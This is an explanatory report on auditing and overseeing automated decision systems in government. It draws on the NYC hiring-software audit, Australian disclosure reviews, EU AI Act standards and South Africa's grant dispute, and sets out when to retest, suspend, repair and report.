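New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year and to publish a summary of the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how well the department had enforced it between July 2023 and June 2025.

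The employer's auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio near 1 means the software selects both groups at similar rates. It doesn't show whether the people selected are suitable, because software that picked applicants at random would also score close to 1.

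The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies and records, and made test calls to the city's 311 helpline. In 75 per cent of the calls, the complaint about hiring software never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The calls tested the complaint line much as planted errors test a reviewer, because the auditors knew where each complaint should have gone and checked where it went.

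The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the independence of the bias auditors and the data they used. If all 17 are real and include the one the department found, the department detected at most 6 per cent of the violations.

But the violations are only potential, and the department declined to investigate them all fully, saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It did agree to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including asking employers to demonstrate their software.

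As Timko and Schmidt describe the audit, nobody ran any of the hiring software on test applicants. The Comptroller checked the department, which had checked documents about the software, so the audit can't show whether any company's software treated applicants unfairly.

Metaxa (2025), a study by researchers outside government, analysed all 116 public bias audits found from the law's first 16 months and describes extensive difficulty in finding them and extracting information. Nobody can tell from the number of audits how many employers ignored the law, because many may fall outside it. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight doesn't need a bias audit.

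Agencies can also take years to act on audit findings. In 2023 the Comptroller criticised how New York City's agencies governed their use of AI. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own.

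### Australia's review of what agencies disclose

Auditors can't test a system they don't know about. Sparke Helmore's *Automated decision-making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* explains that the Act requires Australian agencies to publish information about their decision-making powers. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked what 23 agencies had published about automated decisions, which the law authorises all of them to make.

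IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reported that four agencies disclosed making automated decisions, nine mentioned such decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. Some of those 19 may not use their power to automate decisions, but evidence from elsewhere suggested that two of them did. One regulator said it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both can be true because a fee calculator need not be AI. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner now wants agencies to disclose simple calculators too.

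The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* describes a desktop review of websites that didn't test any decisions. Disclosure also isn't evidence of quality. The four agencies that disclosed their use of automated decision making included Services Australia, one of the two agencies involved in the unlawful payment cancellations, and the health department, which uses an aged-care tool that assessors can't override.

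### Standards for auditing oversight

Auditors need criteria precise enough for two of them to reach the same finding. The AI Act's requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" is not that precise. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are developing technical standards that would make such terms more specific. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards were still unfinished in December 2025, when they included drafts on risk management and quality management.

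ISO/IEC 42105, the international project on human oversight, is meant to produce a guidance document. Guidance contains recommendations rather than requirements, so an auditor could use it to ask better questions but could not fail anyone for departing from it.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) offers one list of what auditors might check. It divides the Act's requirements into 48 parts and links them to 66 checks. Of these, 53 are controls, which concern procedures, documents and safeguards, and 13 are tests, which measure how the system behaves.

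All seven checks under human oversight are controls. Three concern whether users can give consent, set preferences or switch AI functions on and off. The other four cover manual override, operators' ability to supervise the system, the organisation's arrangements for oversight, and audit trails. An assessor could check the override by asking an operator to use it, but none of the seven checks measures whether operators notice when they should use it.

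The same gap appears in the paper's worked example, which covers software that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is testing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. The evidence about the software includes a detection rate and calibration curves, but the evidence about the engineers who check its output includes only that they verify it and can override it. Buscemi and colleagues describe their list as a reference that others can extend, so an auditor could add a check for the share of planted errors that engineers correct.

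For hiring software and most other uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider assesses its own conformity with the Act, without an outside body. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of an Italian bank to write a set of questions for providers of hiring software, which appears in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They warn that a provider that builds on another company's closed language model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to answer the questions. The employer that buys the finished product then has even less information to use in overseeing it.

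### When to test again

A test result describes the system, staff and claimants as they were at the time of the test, so the benefits office should list in advance the changes that would make the result out of date.

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The benefit rises from 600 to 620 | Conformity, with answers worked out from the new text |
| Data | Travel records now reach back five years instead of one | A random sample of decisions that use the new records |
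| Population | A tool built on Swedish prisoners scores Dutch suspects | Ranking and calibration in the new group |
| Staffing | Temporary staff replace experienced ones, or daily caseloads double | Detection of planted errors |
| Supplier's model | A new version of a language model writes the summaries | The system's accuracy and the detection of planted errors |

Both kinds of test are needed when a supplier updates its model, because the new version may make the same number of mistakes but of different kinds. Suppose the old version's hearing summaries contain 80 wrong facts and 20 omissions a month. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong facts and 10 per cent of the omissions, so they find 66 of the 100 errors. If the new version produces 20 wrong facts and 80 omissions, reviewers with the same catch rates find only 24 of the 100. The EDPS recommends reassessing human oversight after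 every update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier staff training obsolete.

The supplier may change the system without the deployer knowing. The deployer can require notice in its contract. It can also run a fixed set of 200 old cases every week and compare the outputs. A language model may give different answers to the same case, so the deployer first has to run the set several times to learn how much variation is normal.

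### Appeals as an alarm

A rise in appeals or complaints is another reason to test. People who appeal may point to faults that nobody at the office has thought to look for. But the number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of errors, as the dispute over a South African grant shows.

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 for people with no income and is worth 370 rand a month, or about 23 US dollars. Regulations passed in April 2022 required people to apply online and often made the results of automated checks final. The checks searched bank accounts and government databases for income. Any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

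The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. This drop is a good reason to investigate, particularly as the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. But it doesn't show how many eligible people the software refused, since others may have found work or never applied online.

Appeal figures could not have supplied the missing evidence. People could appeal only online, which excluded anyone without internet access. And if the staff who decide appeals also treat every deposit as income, they will reject an appeal from a man whose only deposit was a loan, and the original refusal will appear in the statistics as correct.

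The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in August 2026.

Appeal figures can mislead even when the process is fair. Suppose the benefits office underpays 300 people a month and overpays 200, who rarely complain. If 30 of the underpaid people appeal, along with 70 whose payments are right, the office receives 100 appeals and upholds 30. The success rate of 30 per cent is six times the true error rate of 5 per cent, yet the successful appeals account for only 30 of the 500 errors. If the office then moves appeals online and half of each group gives up, it will uphold only 15. A manager might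 report that errors had halved, although the office still makes 500.

The content of appeals is more useful than their number. If 12 of the 30 successful appeals come from people with uneven earnings, an officer should draw a random sample of such claims and work out the payments. In South Africa, officials could draw a random sample of refused applicants and ask them where their deposits came from.

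### Stopping all or part of the system

Before it runs a test, the office should decide what counts as a failure and who can act on one. Otherwise, managers who see that reviewers caught 65 per cent of planted errors may decide that 65 per cent is acceptable.

Suppose the benefits office fails its test because 500 of its 10,000 monthly payments are wrong. Switching the system off would stop those errors, but it could also hurt people. The Netherlands Court of Audit cites the Social Insurance Bank, which stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. The bank's staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. If the benefits office stopped all payments until it had repaired the software, it would harm all 10,000 claimants in order to prevent errors in 500 payments.

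Deciding every claim by hand might also be worse than leaving the system on, since officers working alone get 8 per cent of cases wrong. But the office could suspend the system for only some claims. The 2,000 claimants with uneven earnings account for 400 of the 500 errors. If the officers' error rate is the same for these claimants as for the rest, the options compare as follows.

| Response | Errors, uneven earnings | Errors, other claimants | Total |
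|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system on | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Decide every claim by hand | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Decide only claims with uneven earnings by hand | 160 | 100 | 260 |

Deciding 2,000 claims a month by hand, at half an hour each, takes about 1,000 hours, which is the working time of just over six of the office's ten officers.

An office can also suspend only the most harmful steps. For instance, it can stop sending debt notices while it continues to pay people. Some debts may then take longer to collect, but nobody has to contest a false one in the meantime. The argument for keeping a faulty system running is stronger when the system mainly pays people than when it mainly takes money from them.

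Whatever replaces the system needs testing too. Pausing OxRec, for instance, was an improvement only if Dutch probation staff predict better without the tool than they did with it.

### Finding and repairing past decisions

Suspension protects future claimants, but the office also has to find the people it has already paid wrongly. It should not wait for complaints, because most of these people will not make one.

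If the fault is in the rules, software can do most of the search. The office establishes when the fault began, recalculates every decision since then with the correct rule, and lists the differences. This requires the data behind each decision and the version of the law that applied at the time. An officer should work out a sample of the results by hand, since the recalculation may also be faulty. The search has to cover people who no longer receive the benefit and those the system refused outright, who may not appear in the payment records.

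Errors that reviewers missed are harder to trace. Suppose planted errors show that reviewers miss 40 per cent of wrong payments. About 200 of the 500 errors then get through each month, but the office doesn't know which of its 10,000 decisions contain them. Rechecking all 10,000 decisions would take 5,000 hours for each past month. Rechecking only the claims with uneven earnings would take 1,000 hours and could find about 160 of the 200 errors, if reviewers miss the same share of errors in both groups.

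Correcting the amount may not repair the harm. A woman whom the office underpaid by 100 a month may have borrowed to pay her rent and still owe interest. Someone the office overpaid has probably spent the money in good faith, and a sudden demand for repayment would make him pay for the office's mistake. Before it sends any letters, the office should find out whether the law lets it waive such debts.

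### Reporting the failure and restarting

Each affected person should learn what went wrong, what the decision should have been and how to challenge the correction. The provider should also be told, because the same fault may affect its other customers. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, deployers of high-risk systems will also have to inform the authorities about certain risks. A public account should give the number of cases tested, the errors found, the groups affected and what the office didn't test.

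The EDPS recommends analysing the root cause after a failure instead of looking for a scapegoat. If reviewers missed errors because their screen shows only total earnings and not the three monthly figures, disciplining them would not fix the cause.

Before restarting the system, the office should repeat the failed test with new cases, since the programmers and reviewers may remember the old ones. Someone who didn't make the repair should judge the result. The office should also rerun the tests it passed before, in case the repair broke something else.
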